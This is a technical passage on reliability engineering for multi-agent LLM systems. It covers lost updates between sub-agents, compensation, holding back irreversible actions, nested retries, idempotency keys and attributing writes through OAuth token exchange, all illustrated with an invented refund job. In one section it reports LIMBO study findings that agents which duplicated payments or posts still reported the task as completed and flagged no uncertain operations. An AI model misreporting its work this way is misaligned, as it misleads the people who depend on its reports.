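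If sub-agent 3 writes first, sub-agent 1's $80 balance arrives late. Sub-agent 3's figure would replace it in the fixed order anyway, so CoAgent records the $80 without changing the live balance and notifies sub-agent 3, which again works out $50. If the tool subtracts amounts instead of setting a balance, CoAgent can reorder the writes itself by adding the $30 back, subtracting $20 and subtracting $30 again. Sub-agent 3 then only has to check that its subtraction is still valid.

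The refunds and emails are harder to handle. Lyu and colleagues name external mail and payments as actions that no tool can reverse, and CoAgent blocks such an action until every earlier agent has committed. Sub-agent 2 could therefore look up its charges and correct its balances, but it could not send its first refund until sub-agent 1 had finished all 50 customers. Sub-agent 3 would have to wait for both. The four sub-agents would have to do the steps the manager cares about most one after another.

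### How CoAgent compares with locking and optimistic control

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on their ten pairs of conflicting tasks, half from office work and half from cluster maintenance. Both agents ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, and the researchers tested each method ten times on each pair. The table gives speed and token use relative to running the two agents one after the other.

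| Method | Speed | Tokens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | about the same | only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | misjudged notices in 5% of trials |

Locking and optimistic control produced far more correct results than no coordination, but lost nearly all the speed gained by running agents in parallel. Agents read widely at the start of a task, so under locking each soon held a lock on something the other needed to change. Optimistic control discarded one agent's work in almost every trial. CoAgent's correctness was within about 5% of running the agents in turn. In the canary case it finished in 32.8 seconds, while locking took 53.1 and optimistic control took 63.7.

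Khan found optimistic control much cheaper. Serializable snapshot isolation, a version in which agents work from a fixed view of the data, added about 8% more tokens on one kind of work and made no clear difference elsewhere. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results for optimistic control may differ because a conflict in Khan's model wastes only one round of reading, generating and writing, while an agent in Lyu and colleagues' test had to restart its whole task. If that is the reason, ordinary optimistic control may be enough for a developer who keeps transactions small.

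CoAgent's guarantee also depends on the model, because the proof that its results are serializable assumes that an agent that receives a notice correctly judges what the change affects. The five failures in a hundred trials happened when an agent received the notice and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. In the refund job, the same mistake would leave Ms Lind's balance at $70, with a record showing that sub-agent 3 had the correct information. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors, but they tested only pairs of agents, and a run with four or twenty-five would produce more notices to judge.

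A second limit is that the guarantee covers only peer agents, not a parent's sub-agents, whose reports feed into the orchestrator's final answer. Suppose sub-agent 3 reports that it has corrected 50 balances and then receives a notice that makes it change one of them. The database will be right, but the orchestrator may already have used the original report in its summary for the manager.

CoAgent cannot let agents run arbitrary commands, because it could not determine what the commands read or write. Someone therefore has to build tools for the agents to use. Lyu and colleagues gave this job to another agent, which may inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 maintenance tasks it built 25 tools, 12 of which make changes, and it found a way to reverse all 12. That is encouraging for cluster maintenance, where an operator can usually restore the previous setting, but a billing system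 has more actions that cannot be reversed.

### Compensation

CoAgent's reversals are a form of compensation, in which a second action reverses the effect of an earlier one. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga", which divides a long task into steps that each take effect separately and pairs every step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

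Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the idea to teams of language-model agents. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. For example, if an agent cannot book a flight, the system cancels the hotel and train that other agents have already booked. SagaLLM also records which operations depend on which, to work out what a failure affects. It uses separate agents to validate results rather than relying on a model to check its own work.

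A saga handles failure partway through a task. It does not isolate agents from one another, because each step takes effect immediately and other agents can act on it before the system reverses it. Chang and Geng accept weaker isolation in SagaLLM to avoid holding locks for a long time, but they also require concurrent workflows to end as if they had run one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues object that SagaLLM has no mechanism to ensure this for several agents.

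A careless compensating action can cause a new lost update. Suppose sub-agent 1 reduces Ms Lind's balance from $100 to $80, and sub-agent 3 reads the new balance and reduces it to $50. Sub-agent 1's refund then fails, so its balance correction must be undone. If the compensating action restores the old balance of $100, it also erases sub-agent 3's correction. If it adds $20, the balance becomes $70, which is right as long as only sub-agent 3's $30 refund has gone through. CoAgent avoids the problem by reversing later writes before earlier ones, but a simple saga has no record of what other agents did in between.

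Outside the database, compensation is often incomplete. The company can cancel a hotel room, but it may pay a fee. If it refunds Ms Lind by mistake, it can ask her to return the money or it can charge her card again, but she may have closed the card, and she will see both entries on her statement. An email has no compensating action, because a second email can apologise for the first but can't change the fact that Ms Lind has read it.

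### Holding back what cannot be undone

If the company cannot undo an action, the remaining option is to delay it until nothing can invalidate it. Atomix, the system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, sorts actions by how they can be reversed. It carries out reversible actions, such as database changes, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It can keep other changes, such as edits to local files, in a buffer. It holds requests for irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, and reports to the agent that they are queued.

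Atomix gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the order. The orchestrator keeps a marker for every shared resource, called a frontier, and moves it forward only when all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. Once transaction T has declared that it will read and write nothing more, it can commit if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T),

where R(T) is everything the transaction has read or changed and e(T) is its place in the order. In other words, T waits until no earlier transaction can still touch anything it used. If an earlier one has changed something that T read, Atomix aborts T, and T can try again.

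Suppose each customer row is one transaction, and Ms Lind's row is transaction 7 for sub-agent 1 and transaction 8 for sub-agent 3. Both transactions read a balance of $100. Transaction 7 commits a balance of $80, and Atomix releases its refund and email. Transaction 8 relies on the outdated balance, so Atomix aborts it, and sub-agent 3 tries again from $80. The refund and email from sub-agent 3's first attempt were still queued, so Ms Lind receives neither. Under locking, by contrast, the victim had already paid and emailed 46 customers.

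Mohammadi and colleagues tested the queue with 500 emails that should never go out, because something else in the workflow failed or changed before the end. Atomix sent none of them. A system that used saga compensation sent 400, and one that restored a saved state and replayed the steps sent 200. All the systems delivered 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two other designs also stopped every invalid email, but they needed more code for each tool.

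Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. The researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in a simulated retail service, far more than a company would normally expect. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects, the restore-and-replay design completed 16, and the other designs completed two at most.

Atomix depends on correct tool labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately marked the email tool as reversible, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. If a developer describes too narrowly what a tool reads or changes, Atomix misses conflicts. The prototype runs as a single process, so it does not show how the method would work in a hosted service spread over many machines. Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense, so a refund to the wrong customer would pass every check as long as nobody changed the data in the meantime.

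The queue also limits what an agent can do next. A sub-agent that receives only an acknowledgement can't include the payment service's reference number in the email. For each customer in the refund job, Atomix has to release two irreversible actions, one after the other. If the payment service accepts the refund and the mail server then fails, the transaction is half complete. No software outside those two services can make them succeed or fail together. Atomix retries the failed action a limited number of times, then records which action went out and which did not.

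## Why repeated attempts multiply effects

A retry is safe if the first attempt failed, but software often cannot determine whether it did. If a payment service does not respond in time, the money may have gone out anyway, and a retry would then pay the customer twice. In a job run by an orchestrator, several layers can each retry, usually without a record of the other layers' attempts.

### Five layers that can repeat work

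The lowest layer is the network client, the library that sends a tool's request over the internet. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents a client library that automatically repeats a call when no response arrives, including when the service is just slow to answer. The agent receives only the final outcome, so a refund request that appears once in its history may have reached the payment service three times.

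In Claude Managed Agents, the harness is the next layer that can repeat an action, because it can retry after an error or restart from the session log. If a harness fails after sending a refund but before logging the result, the log contains a request with no result. The new harness must then either send the refund again or treat the request as unresolved. Anthropic's description of the restart does not cover this case.

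The agent itself can also retry. If a sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool-call error, and Claude decides whether to try again. Claude can make the same decision when a payment service times out.

The orchestrator can also dispatch a failed subtask again. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, the orchestrator does this whenever a worker times out, fails a validation check or returns an incomplete record, up to a fixed number of attempts. Working out a tax twice does no harm. But in the refund job, a sub-agent could issue all 50 refunds and then leave a field out of its report, and under the same rule the orchestrator would start the batch again.

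The last layer is an evaluation loop, which sends finished work back for revision. In Claude Managed Agents, a user can define an outcome for the agent to work toward. According to Anthropic, a verdict of "needs revision" starts another cycle, and the loop ends when the result is satisfactory, when it reaches its maximum number of cycles, or when it fails or someone interrupts it. This suits a report, because each revision replaces the previous draft, but a new email doesn't replace one that was already sent. If the evaluator objects that the emails don't mention the refund date, a sub-agent may send corrected emails to 50 customers who already received one. Every earlier call succeeded, so no error prompts the agent to check what it has already done.

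### The arithmetic of nested retries

If each of L layers allows r attempts, one action can lead to as many as r^L calls to the service at the bottom. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives this formula, with an example in which three layers of three attempts make 27 calls. In the refund job, the client might send each request three times, the agent might make the tool call three times, and the orchestrator might dispatch three sub-agents in turn for the same batch. If all five layers allow three attempts each, the maximum is 243 calls. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the same number for five layers of ordinary services above a failing database. When the layers have different limits, the maximum is the product of those limits, so limits of 3, 2 and 2 allow 12 calls.

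Developers have to check whether a setting counts attempts or retries, because retries exclude the first attempt. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes three layers that each retry up to three times. Each layer can then make four attempts, which allows up to 64 calls. A limit of three attempts per layer would allow 27.

The system rarely reaches these ceilings when failures are independent. If each call had a 5% chance of failing, all three client attempts would fail about once in 8,000 tool calls, so the agent would seldom have to respond to a failure. Attempts multiply across the layers when they all fail for the same reason. In an outage, the extra calls add load to the payment service but issue no refunds. If the service instead carries out each request but always answers after the client has stopped waiting, Ms Lind could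 receive 27 payments of $20.

Whether a repeat has a second effect depends on the tool. If a tool refunds one named charge in full, the service can refuse a second request because there is nothing left to refund. A tool that sends a customer a chosen amount has no such limit. Suppose the company's refund tool works this second way.

Retries can do harm even when a tool for correcting balances prevents lost updates. Suppose Ms Lind's balance is $100 and should be reduced by $20. If the database does the subtraction itself, a repeated request leaves the balance at $60 instead of $80. Setting the balance to $80 twice still leaves it at $80, but brings back the risk of a lost update. A conditional write, which sets the balance to $80 only if it is still $100, fails when repeated. However, the agent may take the error to mean that someone else changed the balance. If it then reads $80, subtracts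 $20 and writes $60, it applies the correction twice.

### Restarting a batch after 40 payments

Suppose sub-agent 1 has paid 40 of its 50 customers when it fails. If the orchestrator gives a replacement only the original message, the replacement starts with the first customer. It pays all 40 again before it reaches the remaining 10, so the company issues 90 refunds for a batch of 50.

The result is worse if row 41 caused the failure, perhaps because the record is malformed. Each new sub-agent then stops at the same place. After three attempts, the first 40 customers have three refunds each, which is 80 refunds too many, and the last 10 have none.

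Recording progress prevents most of this. If the sub-agent marks each row as paid in a table that remains after it fails, the replacement can start at row 41. But the table and the payment service are separate systems, so the sub-agent can fail after updating one but before updating the other. If it pays the 41st customer and fails before marking the row, the replacement pays that customer again. If it marks the row first and fails before paying, the replacement skips that customer, who gets no refund. Recording progress after each payment therefore reduces the number of doubtful refunds from 40 to one, but not to zero.

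Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, propose recording much more. Their orchestrator would log every model output and tool response, and a restarted task would reuse the logged results up to the point of failure. They point out that without such a log, the model produces different output when a task is run again. The second run might take the customers in another order, so an instruction to skip the first 40 payments could skip the wrong people. The log is part of a design for future orchestrators, and they do not test it.

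### Writes with an unknown outcome

The last payment before the failure is an ambiguous write, meaning that the caller cannot tell whether it took effect. The usual cause is a timeout, and the agent receives the same message in three different cases. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have carried it out, but the acknowledgement was lost. Or the request may still be in flight, for example in a queue, and take effect after the agent has moved on.

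*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how agents handle these cases in LIMBO, a test environment Li built with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO makes a chosen write go wrong in one of several ways and records every effect in a ledger, so the grade does not depend on the agent's own report. The study covers nine recent models and 25,930 test runs. The table shows how often agents duplicated an effect when a fault occurred, for the six models Li classes as frontier and two weaker ones.

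| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the acknowledgement was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service carried it out but returned a server error | Error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

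The frontier models handled lost acknowledgements well because they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again. This check failed when the first request was still pending. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement, and published it again. The original request then took effect, leaving two posts. GPT-6 Astra had the same fault but asked a human operator instead of posting again, which left only one post. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

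In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

The percentages cover only writes that had already gone wrong, so they don't estimate how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. They may also be too low for agents that receive ordinary instructions. Every task in the main tests ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which the manager's instruction lacks. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve, mostly because the weaker models checked less, and from 58% to 71% on requests still in flight.

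### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single effect

Li proves that no amount of checking solves the in-flight case without a limit on how long a request can stay in flight. Suppose a sub-agent sends a refund without an idempotency key and gets a timeout. The request may never take effect, or it may take effect after a delay of δ. The sub-agent's rule for what to do next can depend only on what it observes.

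An adequate rule must get the customer paid in the world where the request is gone, which requires sending the refund again within some time T. Suppose δ is longer than T plus λ, the time a new payment takes to appear in the service's records. Every lookup before the retry then returns the same answer in both worlds, so the sub-agent also sends the refund again in the second world. When the original takes effect there, the customer has been paid twice. A rule that never sends the refund again avoids the duplicate but leaves the customer unpaid if the request is gone.

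If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the client sends it, the agent can wait for Δ + λ, look up the payment, and trust the answer. Li tested software that made agents wait this way. When requests always landed after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right number of effects in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%, and the average episode took almost 50 minutes. Li found that few services document such a limit.

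Being able to check a write's result can make duplicates more likely. Agents duplicated writes in about 30% of faulty episodes when they could look up the result, but in only 13% when the service offered no lookup. Without a lookup, the frontier models asked a human operator in 87% of cases. Li's own safeguard, a software layer that announced it would check before allowing a repeat, had a similar side effect. With it, GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate on in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%.

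### Why a stable key can

An idempotency key is a label that the caller sends with a write. If the key is new, the service carries out the write and stores the outcome. If the service has already carried out a write with that key, it returns the stored outcome without repeating the write.

Li proves that a caller of such a service gets exactly one effect if it resends the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. Every copy of the request carries the same key, whether it is a delayed original, a retry or a duplicate created by the network, so at most one can have an effect. The caller keeps resending until the service confirms the action, so at least one does. The caller does not need to know why an earlier attempt timed out.

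The proof assumes that the caller can keep retrying for as long as necessary. If a retry limit stops it earlier, the customer may not receive the refund, but still cannot receive it twice. The proof also assumes that the service stores each key for as long as copies of the request can arrive. If the service deletes a key after an hour, that key gives no protection against a sub-agent that restarts the batch after two hours.

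Only two of the eleven write operations in LIMBO that could create duplicates accepted a key. When Li changed the simulated services so that all of them did, the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. For requests still in flight it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without any further change, so the main obstacle was that most of the operations had not accepted them.

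The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys inconsistently. Among in-flight requests, agents reused the original key in 432 cases and caused no duplicates. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent invented a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and substitute it for whatever key the model supplies on a retry. This is sensible because ordinary code can store a key without error, while a model has to reproduce it from context.

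The choice of harness otherwise made little difference. Three commercial harnesses had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal one running the same models.

### Expected duplicates in 200 refunds

Suppose the company's payment service does not accept keys and 5% of the 200 refund requests time out, leaving 10 ambiguous writes. If the acknowledgement was lost in every case, LIMBO's frontier rate of 0.5% gives an expected 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 duplicate refunds per job, or an average of one in every 20 such jobs. If every request was still in flight, the rate of 56% gives an expected 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 duplicates per job. The agents and timeout messages are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the refunds had already gone through when the requests timed out.

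A real job would have a mixture of both kinds of timeout. If one timeout in ten was still in flight and the rest were lost acknowledgements, the expected number would be about 0.6, nearly all of it from the one request still in flight.

The estimate of 5.6 duplicate refunds is probably still too low for refunds without keys, because LIMBO's averages include some writes with built-in protection. No caller can prevent a duplicate when the network delivers an unprotected write twice, so the 74% duplicate rate for double deliveries suggests that about a quarter of the writes were protected. If the protected writes produced almost no duplicates, the in-flight rate for unprotected writes would be about 0.56 ÷ 0.74, or 76%, which raises the estimate to 7.6 duplicate refunds.

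Automatic retries in the network client would cause extra refunds even in the favourable case. If the client makes up to three attempts, and each one takes effect but has a 5% chance of losing its acknowledgement, the expected number of extra refunds is 200 × (0.05 + 0.05²), or 10.5. The sub-agents cannot prevent these by checking, because the repeats happen before they see any result. Similarly, in LIMBO, the share of episodes in which each effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when Li added a client that silently retried timeouts and errors.

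### Whether a replacement sub-agent sends the same key

A key works only if everyone who repeats the action sends the same one. In a fan-out, the repeat may come from a different sub-agent. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

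A hash is a short code that a program calculates from its inputs. The same inputs always give the same code, and any change to them gives a different one. Here the inputs are the agent's identity, the kind of action, its contents, and the time period in which it occurs.

This works within one tool call. The software, a layer around each tool, receives the key once and uses it for both the first attempt and the retry. If the result is ambiguous, the software waits, checks whether the action took effect, and retries only if the check finds that it did not.

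A replacement sub-agent with a new identity would produce a different key for the same refund, and the payment service would treat the refund as a new request. The orchestrator could avoid this by giving the replacement the old identity, but the key also depends on the time period and the contents, which can still change. If periods are ten minutes long and a retry comes 30 seconds after the first attempt, the two have a 5% chance of falling in different periods. A replacement that starts an hour later always falls in a different one. The contents may also differ, since a model asked to write the same email twice will probably choose slightly different words.

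The formula can also merge actions that should stay separate. Suppose a customer has two $20 subscriptions and one sub-agent handles the refunds for both within ten minutes. Unless the contents include the charge number, the two refunds have the same key and the customer receives only one.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. They did not test replacements. At the highest fault level, their method reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison favours their method, because they instructed the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test on one of the tasks, agents that checked but never retried had fewer duplicates (20%) than agents that checked and then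 retried (28%), which suggests that checking accounted for most of the reduction. When limited to one retry, as in their tests, the published algorithm sends the retry and then returns "failure" without reading the response. If the retry had succeeded, a higher layer that relied on this result would repeat the action.

It is safer to derive the key from the business event, which should happen only once. In the invented job, the event is the correction of one wrong charge, so a refund's key could combine the billing fault, the charge number and the word "refund". A program can build all 200 keys from the manager's list before the fan-out and store each with its amount. Every attempt at a given refund then uses the same key, whether it comes from the original sub-agent, its replacement or a revision loop.

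Ms Lind's two refunds have different charge numbers, so both go through. A key made only from the customer and the billing fault would block the second refund. That key is right for the email, though, because she should receive only one message about the fault. The balance corrections can use the refund keys if the database stores each key and subtracts the amount in the same transaction.

The contents need to stay fixed too. LIMBO's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, under which reusing a key with different contents produces an error. If an email service works the same way and a replacement sub-agent rewrites the message, the customer receives no second email, but the sub-agent gets an error that it may misread as a failure to send the email. Storing the original text with the key avoids this.

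Mraz and colleagues would derive keys from an identifier that the orchestrator assigns to each task and passes on to every tool. The keys stay the same when another sub-agent takes over, provided it receives the same identifier. But if the manager finds an incomplete summary in the morning and sends the same request again, the orchestrator creates a new task with new keys. Business keys, which are based on the wrong charges themselves, would stay the same. However, they depend on someone defining the event correctly, so they prevent a second refund for a charge but not a refund for a charge that was never wrong.

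### The missing tests with sub-agents

LIMBO tested agents that worked alone, so each agent had seen its own timeout and could decide to investigate. A replacement sub-agent starts with a fresh context and has no reason to check anything unless the orchestrator tells it about the timeout. LIMBO's figures may therefore be optimistic for work split among sub-agents.

Nobody appears to have measured how often an orchestrator duplicates effects when it replaces a failed sub-agent. Mraz and colleagues ran several agents in parallel on four programming tasks and counted stale reads and overwritten files, but did not test retries. AgentChaos is a tool that injects faults into the model responses of multi-agent systems. Li cites it among studies that measure whether agents complete their tasks but not whether a failed write took effect.

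A slow sub-agent poses the same problem as a request in flight, on a larger scale. Suppose the orchestrator allows an hour for a batch, receives no report from sub-agent 2, and starts a replacement. If sub-agent 2 is merely slow, two agents are paying the same customers. Checking the payment records before starting the replacement helps only with customers whom sub-agent 2 has already paid. Li's first proof also applies here, with the whole batch in place of a single request.

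Parallel work can also mislead an agent that checks for an earlier payment before retrying. Suppose sub-agent 1 gets a timeout on a $20 refund, then finds a $20 payment to the same customer. That payment may be a refund for another subscription, handled in another batch. If sub-agent 1 mistook it for its own, it would skip a refund that the company still owes. Recording the business key with each payment would let sub-agent 1 identify which refund the payment was for.

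### Back-off, retry budgets and stopping rules

Engineers of large services have long limited retries, mainly to avoid overloading a system that is already under strain. They usually start with exponential back-off, in which the client waits longer after each failure, often up to a maximum. The Amazon Builders' Library article adds jitter, a random change to each wait. Without jitter, four sub-agents that met the same outage at the same moment would also retry together.

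A retry budget limits the number of repeats. Google's *Handling Overload* combines two budgets. A request gets at most three attempts, and a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In a severe overload, the first limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level, while adding the second holds it to about 1.1 times. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota, in which each retry uses up tokens and successful requests restore them.

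If each of three nested layers can make up to three attempts, the refund job's 600 writes could lead to as many as 15,600 extra calls. A 10% retry budget for the whole run would allow about 60. The budget has to cover the whole run because a quota inside a network client counts only that client's own retries, and the client treats a tool call repeated by an agent as a new request. Google has clients send the number of earlier attempts with each request, and an orchestrator could pass a similar counter to its sub-agents and their tools.

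Neither measure prevents duplicates. A single retry can pay Ms Lind twice, and 60 extra calls could make 60 extra payments. Back-off gives a delayed request more time to take effect, but this helps only if the agent checks again after the wait. The Amazon article therefore treats calls with side effects as unsafe to retry unless the service makes repeats harmless.

For most operations that use few resources, the Amazon article recommends retrying at a single point in the stack so that layers don't multiply each other's retries. Google places that point directly above the service that rejected the request. If the retries there fail, that layer returns an error marked "do not retry" to the other layers. In the refund job, the best place is probably the tool that calls the payment service, because it has the exact request and its key. The sub-agent and the orchestrator would then receive "unresolved,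 do not repeat" instead of an ordinary timeout. The orchestrator still has to replace a sub-agent that fails altogether, so the keys must remain available after the replacement.

Some errors should not be retried. Google advises against retrying after permanent errors or malformed requests, because the retry will never succeed. The job queues in *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) retry temporary failures three times with growing delays, but wait for the user when an account has run out of credit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes choosing the response by the type of failure, within limits on attempts, time, cost and depth of recovery. Under such a rule, the malformed record in row 41 would go on a list of exceptions, and the batch would continue with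 row 42.

Deadlines can limit late effects as well as wasted work. Google recommends setting one deadline at the top and passing the remaining time down with every call. If a request has 30 seconds left and one service takes 7, the next service gets 23. If the payment service checks the deadline immediately before it sends the money and refuses expired requests, it provides the limit on delay that Li's first proof requires. A sub-agent could then wait until the deadline has passed, allow for the lag in the payment records, and trust the records. The service has to enforce the deadline because a client that stops waiting does not cancel its request.

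In Claude Managed Agents, interrupting the agent does not end a workflow run. If the manager interrupts the main agent and resends the instruction, the original run may still be issuing refunds alongside the new one.

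## What identifies the author of a write

The morning after the refund job, someone at the company opens the billing database's log to find out who left Ms Lind's balance at $70. The job started at 18:00. Sub-agent 3 fetched all 50 of its balances at the start, and sub-agent 1 corrected Ms Lind's account before sub-agent 3 reached it. All four sub-agents used one login, so the log has these two rows:

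| Time | Login | Account | Old balance | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:30:20 | refund-service | Lind | $100 | $80 |
| 18:46:20 | refund-service | Lind | $80 | $70 |

This looks like one author subtracted $20 and later $10. An investigator would probably look for a reason the system entered a $30 refund as $10, and wouldn't find one, because sub-agent 3 subtracted the full $30 from the $100 it had read 46 minutes earlier.

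Hosted services make a shared login the easy choice. In Claude Managed Agents, all agents in a session share the same stored credentials, but a developer can choose which outside servers each predefined agent declares. In an example from Anthropic, the session holds a credential for GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, but only a "researcher" sub-agent declares the GitHub server, so the main agent cannot reach it. These declarations control which agents can use a service, but they do not identify the agent to the service, because four sub-agents that declare the same billing server all reach it with the same credential.

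### The fields that must travel with a write

To make the two rows above useful, the company would have to store more with each write:

| Field | Write at 18:30:20 | Write at 18:46:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | double-charge refunds, from the manager | double-charge refunds, from the manager |
| Run | 1 | 1 |
| Sub-agent | 1 | 3 |
| Attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Credential | issued to sub-agent 1 | issued to sub-agent 3 |
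| Version read | 7 ($100) | 7 ($100) |
| Version replaced | 7 ($100) | 8 ($80) |
| New version | 8 ($80) | 9 ($70) |

The lost update is now visible without opening a transcript, since sub-agent 3 worked from version 7 but replaced version 8. A short program could check all 200 corrections for the same mismatch. It would raise false alarms if the tool subtracted amounts inside the database, where an old reading does no harm.

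The instruction and the run need separate fields because one instruction can lead to several runs. If the manager sends the request again, both runs serve the same instruction, and a customer with two refunds may have received one from each. The attempt number is needed when the orchestrator replaces a sub-agent that failed. The replacement has the same batch and possibly the same name, so without the number its writes look like those of the original. An idempotency key cannot replace the attempt number, because every attempt at a given refund should carry the same key. The key can be used to find all the attempts, but not to tell them apart.

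As with idempotency keys, ordinary software should fill in these fields instead of the model. The billing tool is a natural place for this code. It should store the fields in the same transaction as the new balance, or a crash could leave a write without its record. Recording which version the sub-agent read takes more effort than filling in the other fields, since the tool has to track which version of each balance it last returned to each sub-agent.

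A simpler arrangement usually works. The billing tool can return the database's transaction number with each result, and the agent service's log then records that number in the thread of the sub-agent that made the write. But this fails for an ambiguous write, because the number never reaches the sub-agent. A label sent with the request avoids the problem because both logs can record it before the connection fails.

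A label doesn't prove which agent made a write, because any program with the shared login can put "sub-agent 1" in the field, whether through a bug or on purpose. Stronger evidence requires a credential that identifies the agent.

### Impersonation and delegation

Many web services accept access tokens, short pieces of text that a program presents instead of a password. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), usually called RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another before it calls the next service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, approved it for publication.

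Jones distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, sub-agent 3 would receive a token that identifies it as the manager, so the billing database could not tell them apart. The database's log would show the manager correcting balances all evening, even though the manager had gone home. Under delegation, the token names both the sub-agent and the person it represents.

To obtain a delegated token, the software sends two existing tokens to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The subject token represents the manager and the actor token represents the sub-agent. The server checks both and decides, under its own policy, whether to issue a composite token that contains information about both parties. For sub-agent 3 it might contain the following:

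```
{
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "aud": "billing-database",
  "scope": "balance:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-3",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the subject, the person on whose behalf the work happens. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the previous actor. The token therefore holds the delegation chain from the manager through the orchestrator to sub-agent 3, which the database can store beside each write. "Aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "scope" is what the token permits there.

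An exchange can also narrow the authority at each step. The manager may have the right to change any account in the company. The orchestrator's token could cover only refunds and balances, and sub-agent 3's token could cover only balances and expire after a few minutes. In an example by Jones, a service exchanges the token it received for one that works only at a single backend service and expires after a minute.

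Jones explains that a request for several rights at several services asks for every right at every service. If a sub-agent requests "read" and "pay" at the billing database and the payment service, it asks for four permissions, although it may need only two. Developers can avoid this by using a separate token for each service.

Narrow tokens would not have protected Ms Lind's balance, because her account belongs to two batches and both sub-agents would have had permission to change it. But if each token listed the accounts it covered, the software preparing the tokens could detect an account listed in two of them and report the overlap before any sub-agent started.

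Exchanged tokens are also largely independent of the token they came from. Jones treats the exchange as a one-time event, so the standard does not require that revoking the manager's token also revoke the four that the sub-agents hold, though some systems may do so. A short lifetime limits how long a forgotten token can do damage.

### What the token standard leaves open

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking them. If A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D, each exchange can be valid by itself while D has no standard way to establish the path the request took. An earlier version of the proposal, an IETF draft, describes the prior actors in a nested token as informational only. The number of entries can also differ from the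 number of agents, because some systems list an agent twice when it exchanges its token twice.

The draft would give each workflow an identifier at the start, and every later token would keep it. An agent joins the chain only when it acts toward another service, not when it merely receives a token. The draft has two levels of evidence. In the "declared" version, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the "verified" version, each actor also signs a statement about its step, and the token carries a cryptographic summary that links the steps together. An auditor who has kept the signed statements can check the sequence without relying only on the authorization server.

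This design doesn't suit a fan-out well because each chain is linear. Prasad and colleagues represent each branch in a separate token and treat finding sibling branches as out of scope. In the refund job, the tokens of sub-agents 1 and 3 would both lead back to the orchestrator and carry the same workflow identifier, but neither would refer to the other. An investigator would have to search the database log for two writes to one account under that identifier. The tokens would identify the run and the sub-agent, but the company would still have to record the attempt and the version read.

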